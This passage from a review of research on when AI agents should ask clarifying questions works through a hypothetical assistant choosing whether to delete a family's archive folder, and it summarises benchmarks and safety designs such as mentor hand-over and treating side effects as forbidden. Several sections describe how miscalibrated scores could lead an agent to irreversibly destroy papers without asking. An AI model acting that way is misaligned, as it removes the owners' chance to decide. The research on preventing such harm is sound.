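Each of these estimates can be wrong. The list can omit the hypothesis that matters. The ratings in step 2 can mislead because they measure how well each hypothesis fits the request, not how common the wish is. "Please free some space" fits all three archive hypotheses, so a model might rate them 9, 8 and 8, which gives H2 a probability of 0.32. The assistant would then value the question about records at 3.28 points. But if only 1% of families with such a folder care about the records, the question is worth 0.48 points.

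A useless question can look valuable if the model restates its probabilities after each imagined reply. Under Bayes' rule, the probabilities after each possible reply, weighted by how likely that reply is, average to the current probability, but the model's stated probabilities may not. Suppose the assistant imagines asking whether the family sorts its photographs by date or by place, and the model lowers the probability of H2 from 0.2 to 0.05 after either reply because a longer conversation makes it more confident. Deletion would then score 7.5, compared with 6.8 for moving the files now, so the question appears to be worth 0.7 points even though it reveals nothing about the records.

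Simulated replies can overstate a question's value by leaving out variation in how people answer. REVOIR writes one reply per hypothesis about people's wishes, which assumes that people with the same wishes always give the same reply. If half of the families who care only about space would say "yes, records matter" out of caution, the question about records is worth 2.2 points, not the 2.8 that the assistant would calculate.

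The scores may be the most serious problem for decisions like the family's. On REVOIR's rating scale, 0 means an answer is wrong or misses the user's intention entirely. Destroying the family's papers would therefore score 0 instead of −40, the same as leaving the drive alone. Deletion would then have an expected score of 8, higher than cold storage, and the question about records would appear to be worth only 1.6 points. If asking lowered the score by 2 points, the assistant would delete the folder without asking.

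### Testing the calculation on four tasks

Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. In a game of 20 Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for 1 point. In a medical version of the game, it had to identify one of 15 diseases for 10 points. In the third task, it saw five of a user's past flight choices and predicted which of three new flights the user would prefer. In the fourth, it shopped online based on a request the researchers had made vague, such as "buy a t-shirt" when the user wanted a red Adidas one in medium.

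The method was compared with four alternatives: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it is unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold. The number of questions and the threshold were set to whichever of several values did best. This makes the comparison demanding, since a designer wouldn't normally know the best values in advance.

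Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, by up to 1.36 points when the penalty for asking questions was high. Their detailed results are less favourable. The table shows combined scores for the two guessing games, and the totals fit ten animal games plus one diagnosis, so a perfect score before subtracting question penalties would be 20.

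| Model | Cost per question | VoI method | Best alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.40 (up to 20 questions every time) | −0.26 |
| Gemini | 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (confidence threshold) | 0.34 |
| Gemini | 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (confidence threshold) | 0.84 |
| Gemini | 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (five questions every time) | 1.36 |
| Gemini | 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (confidence threshold) | −0.90 |
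| Gemini | 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) | −0.96 |

The gain of 1.36 points was with Gemini at a cost of 0.05, the middle of the five costs tried, and the method lost at the two higher costs. Dong and colleagues also highlight a larger gap, 14.14 against 11.49, but that was with GPT-4.1 at the lowest cost and only against confidence thresholds. Asking up to 20 questions every time scored higher, at 14.40. A second table gives the method's score with Gemini at a cost of 0.05 as 4.05 instead of 5.01, and the best alternative there scored 3.79, which would shrink the gain from 1.36 to 0.26. The tables also show narrow losses in the shopping task with both models at a cost of 0.05. That makes five losses in all, which is hard to reconcile with 18 out of 20.

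An agent that used this method with accurate estimates would do at least as well on average as one that never asked, because it would ask only when it expected a net gain. At a cost of 0.20, this agent did worse, so it probably overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases, where ten times as much was at stake.

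The method does save designers from choosing a threshold, and it often asks efficiently. In the flight task, GPT-4.1 did as well asking an average of 1.5 questions as it did always asking four. One pair of games shows how the method responds to the stakes. With a 90% confidence threshold, the agent asked 17 questions to identify an animal, while with the VoI method it stopped after eight, with 55% confidence in the right animal. In a medical case, the agent using the threshold stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis. The VoI method estimated the ninth question's value at 0.70 points, far above the 0.05 penalty for asking it, so the agent continued and reached the right diagnosis after 13 questions.

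### REVOIR on ambiguous questions

REVOIR's first test used 2,000 ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. A language model simulated the user and was given the intended meaning of each question. Another scored the final answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a reference answer.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built a variant of REVOIR that maximizes information gain but is otherwise identical, so the comparison shows the effect of choosing questions to improve the answer rather than to reduce uncertainty. With GPT-5.4-mini, this variant and a simple uncertainty threshold were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR's best score was 0.553, with 5.6 questions per conversation. The information-gain variant's best score was 0.540, with 5.3 questions,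 and it did no better when it could ask nine.

These differences in accuracy are small. The Llama model scored 0.495 when it answered immediately and 0.619 when it saw the right answer and only had to rephrase it, so REVOIR's questions recovered a little under half of the possible gain. ReAct, a common agent design that reasons in words before each step, scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions. REVOIR also processed four to eight times as much text as ReAct. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the burden of an interruption relative to that of computing, but REVOIR penalized a message only when it passed a word limit, such as 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. A short question sent in the middle of a job interview would therefore carry no penalty.

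In a second version of the test, users could correct wrong answers, and REVOIR asked fewer questions. At the most generous word limit, its questions fell from 5.6 to 2.6 per conversation, and accuracy rose slightly. Users also made 1.3 corrections, bringing the total to 3.9 exchanges. The information-gain variant's total rose from 9.1 to 10.2. But at the strictest limit, REVOIR's total also rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

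REVOIR estimates the probability of a correction as 1 minus the probability of its leading hypothesis, whatever the action. This is a reasonable shortcut when a wrong answer wastes a few seconds. In the archive example, the estimate would be 0.4 for both moving the folder and deleting it, though the family can correct only the move.

More reasoning didn't help ordinary agents decide when to ask. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above "low", the ReAct agent asked very few questions, and its accuracy improved only unevenly. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether to ask. More reasoning can't reveal which film a user had in mind if nothing in the conversation indicates it.

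Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided the problem in another way. It answered the Santa question by listing the actors from four versions. When it used more than minimal reasoning, its immediate answers scored higher than every method that asked questions, though the scoring didn't penalize long answers. Covering every interpretation removes the need to ask, as the spare encrypted disk did in the archive example. This works for facts about films, but not when the interpretations require incompatible actions, such as deleting a folder and keeping it.

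### REVOIR on household preferences

The second test, the ADAPT benchmark, is closer to a question about values. An agent makes breakfast in a simulated kitchen for a user with a hidden list of preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score is the percentage of those preferences that the result satisfies. The table gives results for users who did not appear in the systems' training or examples. All the methods used Llama 3.1 70B.

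| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| REVOIR, whole lists, no examples | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Sees the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR's best version beat the fine-tuned model by 13 percentage points while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report a range of 56–59%, but the 59% comes from users whose own preference profiles were among the examples in the prompt. The 56% for new users is a better guide to how the system would perform for people whose profiles it hasn't seen.

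REVOIR's performance depended most on how it represented its hypotheses. When each hypothesis was a complete list of preferences and the system had no examples, it did no better than ReAct. It came close to the agent that always asked, while asking a tenth as many questions, when it kept a separate probability for each preference. A handful of complete lists covers very few of the possible combinations, and one wrong item can lower the rating of a list that is otherwise right. Separate probabilities let the system ask about non-dairy milk without settling the other preferences first. But this method treats the preferences as independent, and a real family's wishes about records and privacy may well be connected.

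The examples added another 6.5 points without the model asking more questions, so they must have helped by showing it what people usually prefer for breakfast. An assistant for a shared drive would need similar examples of what families care about in old folders.

### How people checked the simulated users

All the users in these experiments were simulated. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine members of their university to check the simulated user in the question-answering test. The reviewers read finished conversations, learned what the user had meant, and said whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 conversations. They mostly agreed when it accepted an answer, but agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections. The simulated user was therefore stricter than the reviewers, which may have increased the number of corrections.

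The reviewers also compared pairs of answers to test the model that did the scoring. They judged 39 of 96 pairs equally good. In the other 57, their preference matched the model's ranking 41 times (72%), so a difference of 0.01 in accuracy is weak evidence.

These checks covered how conversations ended, but not whether people would have answered the clarifying questions as the simulated user did. They also didn't cover the breakfast task, where REVOIR had its largest advantage. The simulated user in that task answered from a fixed list and told the agent when it was flexible about something. In a separate test with Llama models, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the simulated user reply dismissively a fifth of the time, for example with "just go with your best guess". REVOIR kept its lead when its first answer was final.

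### Missing tool parameters

Many agents act by calling tools, which are functions with named fields to fill in. A tool that archives files might need a cut-off age and a destination. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws its hypotheses from these fields and uses the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) to decide which fields to ask about.

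Suppose the family tells the assistant to archive its old files. The cut-off age is equally likely to be one year or five, and the destination is the usual archive with probability 0.9. If a completely correct call is worth 1 and anything else 0, acting without asking has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Learning the age would raise this to 0.9, while learning the destination would raise it only to 0.5, so the assistant should ask about the age first.

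Working from a tool's definition is much easier than inventing hypotheses about what a person wants. The definition specifies which fields exist and often which values they allow, so the system can separate doubt about the request from the language model's own unreliability. Suri and colleagues also penalize repeated questions about the same field. Their agent's coverage of ambiguous tasks was 7–39% higher than that of strong prompting and uncertainty-based methods, which asked 1.5 to 2.7 times as many questions. When they used the same measure of uncertainty to train models, accuracy on When2Call, a test of deciding when to call a tool, rose from 36.5% to 65.2% for a small model and from 36.7% to 62.9% for a larger one.

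The method depends on the tool's fields covering what matters. A function that deletes a folder may need only the folder's name. Once the assistant has the name, no field is left to prompt a question about records.

### Training a model to ask

Calculating the value of each question during a conversation takes many model calls. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) do this work in advance by training a separate language model, the clarifier, to read an agent's tool results and decide whether to ask the user a question.

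The training data include a written statement of the user's true goal. After each practice question and reply, the system computes the average log probability that the clarifier's model assigns to each successive word or word fragment of that statement. The reward is the increase in this average from before the exchange. If a reply raised the typical probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward would be ln(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.18. Not asking earns 0. The simulated user reveals details only in response to specific, relevant questions, so that the clarifier can't earn rewards by asking vague ones.

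Across five agents, success rose by 3.7%, with an average of 0.3 extra steps. In a more detailed test, a small clarifier was trained on customer-service tasks for a shop, then tested on new shop tasks and on airline tasks.

| Clarifier | Shop tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Average times used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on another model's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
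| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The improvement from information gain amounts to about two of the 115 shop tasks and one or two of the 50 airline tasks. The difference between the two kinds of training is clearer. Rewarding questions that another model rated highly helped in the shop tasks but hurt performance in the unfamiliar airline setting.

Deng and colleagues' reward doesn't account for the user's time, and it weights every part of the goal equally. That matters less here than it would for the archive, because the benchmark's written goals contain mostly details the agent needs. If the goals also described how the family sorts its photographs, the clarifier would earn rewards for asking about that.

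*CLAIM* (2026) ties information gain more closely to the decision. It generates several answers to a request, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups before and after a possible clarification. It then trains a model on the questions that reduce the entropy most. Clarifying a detail that doesn't change the answer scores zero, even though it reduces uncertainty about the user's whole intention. But the method treats a trivial difference between answers the same as a disastrous one.

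### When in a task a clarification helps

An agent on a long job may discover a gap in its instructions only after it has started. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly the missing information loses its value. They reason that the information is worth at most its initial value multiplied by the share of the work that doesn't yet depend on it. If the archive assistant must handle ten similar folders and can't revisit finished ones, learning whether records matter is worth 28 points before the first folder and 8.4 after the seventh.

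The researchers used 84 tasks from LHAW, a benchmark that Pu and colleagues published in 2026, made up of 285 instructions that each leave out something important. The missing information could be the goal, an input such as which data to use, a constraint, or background knowledge. The agent couldn't ask for it. Instead, the researchers supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that the job usually took with full instructions. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, for short jobs using software tools (MCP-Atlas) and repairs to real computer code (SWE-Bench Pro).

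| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool jobs | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, tool jobs | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, code repairs | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, code repairs | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Constraint, code repairs | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

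In the tool jobs, learning the goal early helped almost as much as having it from the start, but most of that benefit was gone by 30% of the way through. Information about inputs lost its value more slowly. The results only partly support Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that any clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than none. Late information about inputs lowered success in the tool jobs, but only by about two cases out of 28. In the code repairs, information still helped when it arrived 90% of the way through. A third set of tasks, simulated office work, was so difficult that agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, and timing made little visible difference.

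Some of the groups are small, and some oddities in the table are probably due to chance, such as agents doing better with an input supplied at 10% than with full instructions. The strongest result is the steep early fall for goals in the tool jobs. It suggests that an agent should establish the goal of a short job before starting, but it doesn't show how early an agent should ask in other kinds of work.

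### How often agents ask

In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask a simulated user for help during office tasks, with 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude. That is late to ask about a missing goal but, judging by the tool jobs, still early enough to ask about a missing input. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer of its sessions (3% compared with 11%), though the models differ in too many ways for this to show that Claude's questions were better. The sessions covered only seven underlying tasks, and all three models now have successors, so these rates are weak evidence about how often agents in real use stop to ask.

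*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) measures how much worse agents perform when they fail to ask for information they need. With complete information, leading agents passed 75–89% of its tasks. When the researchers withheld information and let the agents decide whether to ask for it, the pass rate fell to 4–24%. The agents therefore had the skill to do the tasks but usually didn't get the missing information.

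The benchmark also scores the questions themselves, combining precision (the share of questions that address a real gap) with recall (the share of gaps that the agent asks about). An agent that asked ten questions and covered four of eight gaps would have a precision of 0.4, a recall of 0.5 and a combined score of 0.44. An agent can't score well by asking about everything, because that raises recall but lowers precision. Training a model on a version of this score improved both its questions and its results, including on kinds of work it wasn't trained on. However, the score counts all gaps equally, so it doesn't measure whether an agent asks first about the gaps where a mistake would do the most damage.

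### Missing details and contested values

Most of this evidence concerns details that the user knows but left out, such as their shirt size when using a shopping agent or the quarter an office report should cover. Researchers can build such tests by deleting part of a complete instruction, which gives them a correct answer to score against. A question about values may have no such answer. The family may never have considered whether to keep the old letters after the people who wrote them die, in which case there is no complete instruction to start from.

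The flight and breakfast tasks come closer, because the agent has to weigh preferences that can differ between people. But each simulated user has one fixed set of preferences and can report them when asked. The stakes are also low and roughly equal, since using the wrong milk and serving the drinks late each count as one violated preference. REVOIR's success on the breakfast task is reasonable evidence that a language model can guess everyday tastes and pick useful questions about them, but it provides little evidence about whether the same model can judge how much worse it is to lose a family's papers than to leave a drive full.

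These tests also leave out disagreement between people about values. One family member asks the agent to free some space, but the folder may matter to several. If a daughter wants the letters kept and her father wants them gone, the true answer to "Does privacy matter?" will depend on which of them replies. A simulated user with a single list of preferences can't produce that disagreement, so an agent that does well in these tests may still treat the first reply as the whole family's answer.

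## Asking when probabilities and scales are in doubt

Calculating a question's value of information (VoI) assumes that a point under one value hypothesis is worth the same as a point under another. Nothing in H1 or H2 establishes this. Suppose the assistant's designers had divided all of H2's scores by ten, so that deletion scores −4 and cold storage 0.8. H2 would still rank the actions in the same order, and the ratios between their scores would be the same. But the expected score of deletion would rise to 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × (−4) + 0.2 × 10 = 7.2, and the expected score of storage would fall to 5.36. The assistant would now delete the folder by default, and the question about records would be worth 0.96 points instead of 2.8, so if asking loses 1 point, the assistant would delete the folder without asking.

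A rough idea of the scale is often enough to decide whether to ask. Let s be the number that multiplies H2's scores. The question about records is worth 9.6s when s is below about 0.29, and 2.8 for any larger s. If asking loses 1 point, it is worthwhile whenever s exceeds about 0.104, so the assistant needs to know only whether a point under H2 is worth more than about a tenth of a point under H1. However, evidence about which hypothesis is true, such as the family's behavior, doesn't show how H2's points compare with H1's.

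### Proposals for a common scale

The same problem arises when someone is unsure which moral theory is right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that the right way to decide depends on how much information the theories provide. Some theories only rank the options, while others also indicate how much better one option is than another. Sometimes these differences can be compared between theories, and then the person can choose the option with the highest expected score, as the archive assistant does.

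When theories provide only rankings, MacAskill and colleagues draw an analogy with voting. One voting rule, the Borda count, gives an option one point for each option ranked below it. If the points under each hypothesis are weighted by its probability, deletion wins with 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points, against 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 for storage. The rule ignores the size of the loss under H2. Its result also depends on how many similar options are on the list. If the assistant could choose among four storage companies, ranked next to each other in the same order under every hypothesis, the best company would get 4.2 points and deletion 4.0. The count also doesn't help the assistant decide whether a question is worth the family's time, because there is no way to convert places in a ranking into minutes of their attention.

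The book discusses variance voting for theories that measure differences but share no scale. It rescales each theory's scores so that their variance, the average squared distance from their mean, is the same for every theory. In the archive example, the variance is 18.7 under H1 and H3 and 440.9 under H2. To equalize them, the assistant would divide H2's scores by √(440.9/18.7) ≈ 4.9. Deletion would then score 6.4 and storage 5.5, so the assistant would delete the folder by default, but the question about records would still be worth about 2 points.

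Variance voting stops a theory from gaining influence just because someone wrote its scores in large numbers. But if H2's numbers are large because losing the papers really would be terrible, the method discards that information. The result also depends on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the assistant could fill the drive with extra copies of the folder, which scores −20 under H1 and H3 and 8 under H2. This option makes the scores under H1 and H3 vary much more, so H2 gains influence. After rescaling, storage beats deletion, even though the extra copies are by far the worst choice.

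The assistant could also treat the scale as uncertain and take an average, but the recommendation then depends on which hypothesis supplies the unit. Suppose a point under H2 is equally likely to be worth one point or a tenth of a point under H1. On average it is worth 0.55 of H1's points, so the assistant should move the files. But a point under H1 is then equally likely to be worth one or ten points under H2, which averages 5.5. In H2's points, deletion scores 36 and storage 30.2, so the assistant should delete the folder.

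With a single family, it is more practical to look for something that matters equally under every hypothesis. If a minute of the family's time is worth the same whether or not they care about records, the assistant can measure every outcome by how many minutes they would give up to get or avoid it. It can measure the burden of asking in minutes too. But a family that values its privacy may resent a minute of questions more than a family that only wants space, and then minutes no longer work as a common unit.

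Even with a perfect scale, an improbable theory with enormous stakes can determine the choice, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that deleting or moving the folder would be a disaster scored at −1,000,000 points. This lowers the expected score of both actions by about 100 points, so the assistant leaves the folder alone. It would also give up up to about 6.8 points to ask whether the danger is real. Variance voting would reduce the influence of this hypothesis, but it would do so even if the danger were real.

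### Minimax regret

An assistant that doesn't trust its probabilities can use minimax regret, a rule that requires only a list of hypotheses and their scores. The assistant finds each action's largest regret under any hypothesis, then chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest.

| Action | Regret under H1 | Regret under H2 | Regret under H3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
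| Move to cold storage | 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

The assistant should therefore move the files. To evaluate a question, it finds the best action after each reply and takes the largest regret that could still remain:

- After asking about records, the largest remaining regret is 0. The assistant moves the files if they matter and deletes them if they don't.
- After asking about privacy, it is 2. If privacy doesn't matter, the assistant moves the files, which has a regret of 2 under H1.
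- After asking whether space is all that matters, it is 8. If the answer is "no", H2 and H3 both remain possible, and moving the files has a regret of 8 under H3.

Asking about records lowers the largest regret by 8 points, and asking about privacy lowers it by 6. Asking about space has a VoI of 1.2 but doesn't lower the largest regret, because it helps in a likely case rather than the worst one.

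Minimax regret still requires a common scale. If the designers divide H2's scores by ten, the largest regret of deletion falls to 4.8, so deletion becomes the best action. The rule also treats a hypothesis with probability 0.001 the same as one with probability 0.6. The maximum-regret rule described earlier for choosing comparisons is less extreme because it multiplies possible losses by the hypotheses' probabilities.

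A simpler rule, maximin, is to choose the action with the highest worst-case score. It can fail when every action scores badly under some hypothesis. Suppose the family might be so annoyed about the full drive that every action scores −50. All three actions would then have the same worst-case score, so maximin would give no reason to prefer one. Minimax regret would be unaffected, because no action has any regret when all are equally bad.

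In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012, first presented in 2009) used minimax regret to decide what to ask about an unknown reward function. Their system has an upper and a lower bound for the reward of each action in each state. It asks whether a particular reward is at least the midpoint of its range, so either answer halves the range. To choose which reward to ask about, it finds the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, then the alternative policy and reward function that give that policy its largest regret. It asks about a reward that is still very uncertain and that at least one of the two policies would often collect.

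They tested this on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. On average, the system found a policy that it could prove optimal in fewer than 100 questions. At that point, 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, measured by the total width of the ranges. A rule that always halved the widest range left only 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. Much of the questioning served to prove that the policy was good, since the system typically found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions.

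In a larger test, the system had to divide computing resources between two servers. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and those questions covered only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action, compared with 68% for a version that used maximin. But exact calculation was too slow at this size, so Regan and Boutilier used an approximation that can underestimate the largest regret, and a system that relied on it could stop asking too soon. The simulated users also always answered correctly, although one wrong answer could have permanently excluded the true reward.

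### Treating unknown side effects as forbidden

A system can avoid comparing some values by treating them as constraints. In Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), a robot divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those nobody has mentioned. It must not change the unmentioned features until the user gives permission.

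In their example, the robot has to switch something off as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route would dirty a carpet, and others involve moving a box or opening a door. To find which features are worth asking about, the robot first plans as if it could change anything. That route crosses the carpet, so the robot puts the carpet on a list. It then plans again with the carpet forbidden, adds to the list whatever the new route would change, and repeats this with each combination of listed features forbidden. It never needs to ask about one box and one door, because none of the best routes would disturb them.

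If the robot can ask about only a few of the remaining features, it chooses the question whose worst-case regret is smallest. Regret here means how much better the robot could have done by asking about a different set of the same number of features. Suppose the archive assistant doesn't have permission to delete the folder or move it to storage, and can ask about only one of these actions. With permission, deleting the folder would score 10 points and moving it would score 8. If the assistant asks about deletion, the worst case is that the family would have allowed only storage, so it misses 8 points. If it asks about storage, the worst case is that they would have allowed only deletion, so it misses 10. It should therefore ask about deletion.

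Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 1,500 random layouts of a small grid with ten carpets. The method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in much less time. Its advantage over a simpler greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. When users were almost certain to give permission, the greedy method did just as well.

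The robot never changes anything without permission, so it stays safe even if it asks a poor question. But the job may be impossible within those limits. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), a later paper by the same researchers, addresses this case. Its system asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

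These methods require scores only for the task itself, such as the length of a route. They don't have to compare a dirty carpet with a broken vase, because both are forbidden until the user allows them. But this means a harmless side effect can block a useful action just as a serious one can. And if the designers never listed "the last copy of the folder" as a feature, the assistant won't know that it needs permission to destroy that copy.

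### Pessimistic agents with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, aim to prevent harms that designers can't describe in advance. They define an idealized agent that can hand control to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a fraction β of its belief.
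2. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward under any model it has kept. It chooses the policy for which this worst case is best.
3. It draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its belief, and calculates how well the mentor would do.
4. It lets the mentor act if the mentor's result exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst case is zero.

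In the archive example, if β is 0.5, the assistant considers only H1 and prefers to delete the folder. If β is 0.9, it has to include all three hypotheses. The worst-case scores are then −40 for deletion, 2 for storage and 0 for leaving the files, so it prefers storage.

The safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, provided that a computer can check for E within certain limits on time and memory. It also assumes that the agent's models include the true world and every variation of it that a program can compute within those limits. One variation matches the real world exactly until E happens, after which all rewards are zero. No observation can rule out this variation before E happens. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps it in mind, and either chooses something else or lets the mentor act. If w is the agent's initial probability for this variation, the probability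 that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w.

If w is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to guarantee a probability of 99%.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of handing over control falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between two actions, although one always earns twice as much as the other, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

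But they don't show how quickly the mentor's involvement declines, and the agent takes too much computation to build except with very simple models. The theorem also protects only against unprecedented events. If the mentor once deletes a folder of bank letters for a family that doesn't want them, deleting bank letters is no longer unprecedented. The theorem might still cover a narrower event, such as deleting letters from a particular bank. But if the agent gives simple models more weight, a narrower event will usually have a smaller w and require even more pessimism.

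*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a simpler design. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also assigns some probability to receiving a large negative reward. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected reward falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random, for longer periods, so the agent can learn from what they do. There can be several mentors, and they only need to know a safe action, not recognize every dangerous one.

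They prove that simple unprecedented events happen only when a mentor causes them. They also bound how quickly the agent learns, which the 2020 result didn't do. The number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than the best mentor grows no faster than roughly T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps. Random handovers become less frequent, but slowly. At step t, one starts with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln(t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, mentors control more than half of the steps around the thousandth, about 19% around the millionth and about 3% around the billionth. These figures exclude handovers that happen because the agent expects low rewards. The design assumes that the agent's models include the true environment, and its ideal form can't be computed.

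### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, describe an agent that decides when to ask a mentor for help without using probabilities over models of the world. It asks when its situation differs too much from those in which it has already had help. They judge the agent by its chance of getting through all its decisions without a catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm. This standard is demanding, since an agent that is 99.99% safe on each decision has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 safely.

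The main assumption, local generalization, is that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Following the advice for situation x′ in situation x, instead of the advice for x, changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d(x, x′), where d is the distance between the situations and L is a constant.

Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption isn't enough. If the share of decisions on which an agent asks for help falls to zero, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. In such a case, the possible situations fall into many small sections, each with its own right answer, and advice about one section doesn't help with the others. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but together they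 make a catastrophe almost certain.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. It keeps a weight for each policy in the class and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It asks for help at random some of the time, and also whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor took the proposed action. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one is. Over time, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of decisions that need help both approach zero.

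However, this can take a very long time. When n measurements describe a situation, the extra risk and the number of questions scale roughly as follows: the risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table applies these formulas to a million decisions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Measurements per situation | Extra risk of catastrophe | Decisions that need help |
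|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 10 | 52% | 720,000 |

These are upper bounds, so an actual system might do much better, but they give little reassurance about something as complicated as a family's files.

A useful agent has to do more than avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to ordinary rewards when some actions can't be undone. Its measure compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and makes every decision. Some earlier measures compared an agent with the best policy only from wherever the agent had ended up, so an agent that had ruined everything could count as doing perfectly from then on. Under the new measure, the agent's average shortfall and its rate of asking both approach zero, even if it never meets exactly the same situation twice. The guarantee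 again relies on local generalization and becomes much weaker as n grows.

Without a mentor, the agent can only act or abstain. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) proves that an agent that always starts by acting can have infinite expected regret. But if every situation is very different from those it already knows, a cautious agent has no safe way to find out which actions are good, and its average regret can't be guaranteed to fall to zero. A cautious agent can still learn when its situations are independent draws from the same distribution.

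An assistant can be familiar with a type of file and still not know what its owner wants done with it, as with the old bank letters mentioned earlier. Two folders of letters can look almost identical even though one family needs its letters and another wants them gone. Local generalization would fail in this case unless the assistant also measured something about what each family wants.

### Comparing the rules

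| Rule | Probabilities needed? | Common scale needed? | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Yes | Yes | Skips a vital question if a probability or scale is wrong |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | Asks about far-fetched possibilities |
| Unknown side effects forbidden | No | Only for the task | Does little without permission |
| Pessimism with a mentor | Yes | Yes | Takes too much computation and relies on a safe mentor |
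| Ask when unfamiliar | No | Only for the risk of catastrophe | Misses familiar-looking dangers and may ask very often |

All of these rules still depend on human judgment. Even a rule that doesn't require a scale of values requires someone to decide which side effects to list or what counts as a catastrophe. Some families would consider the loss of old tax papers irreparable, while others would say that about letting an outside company read their letters.

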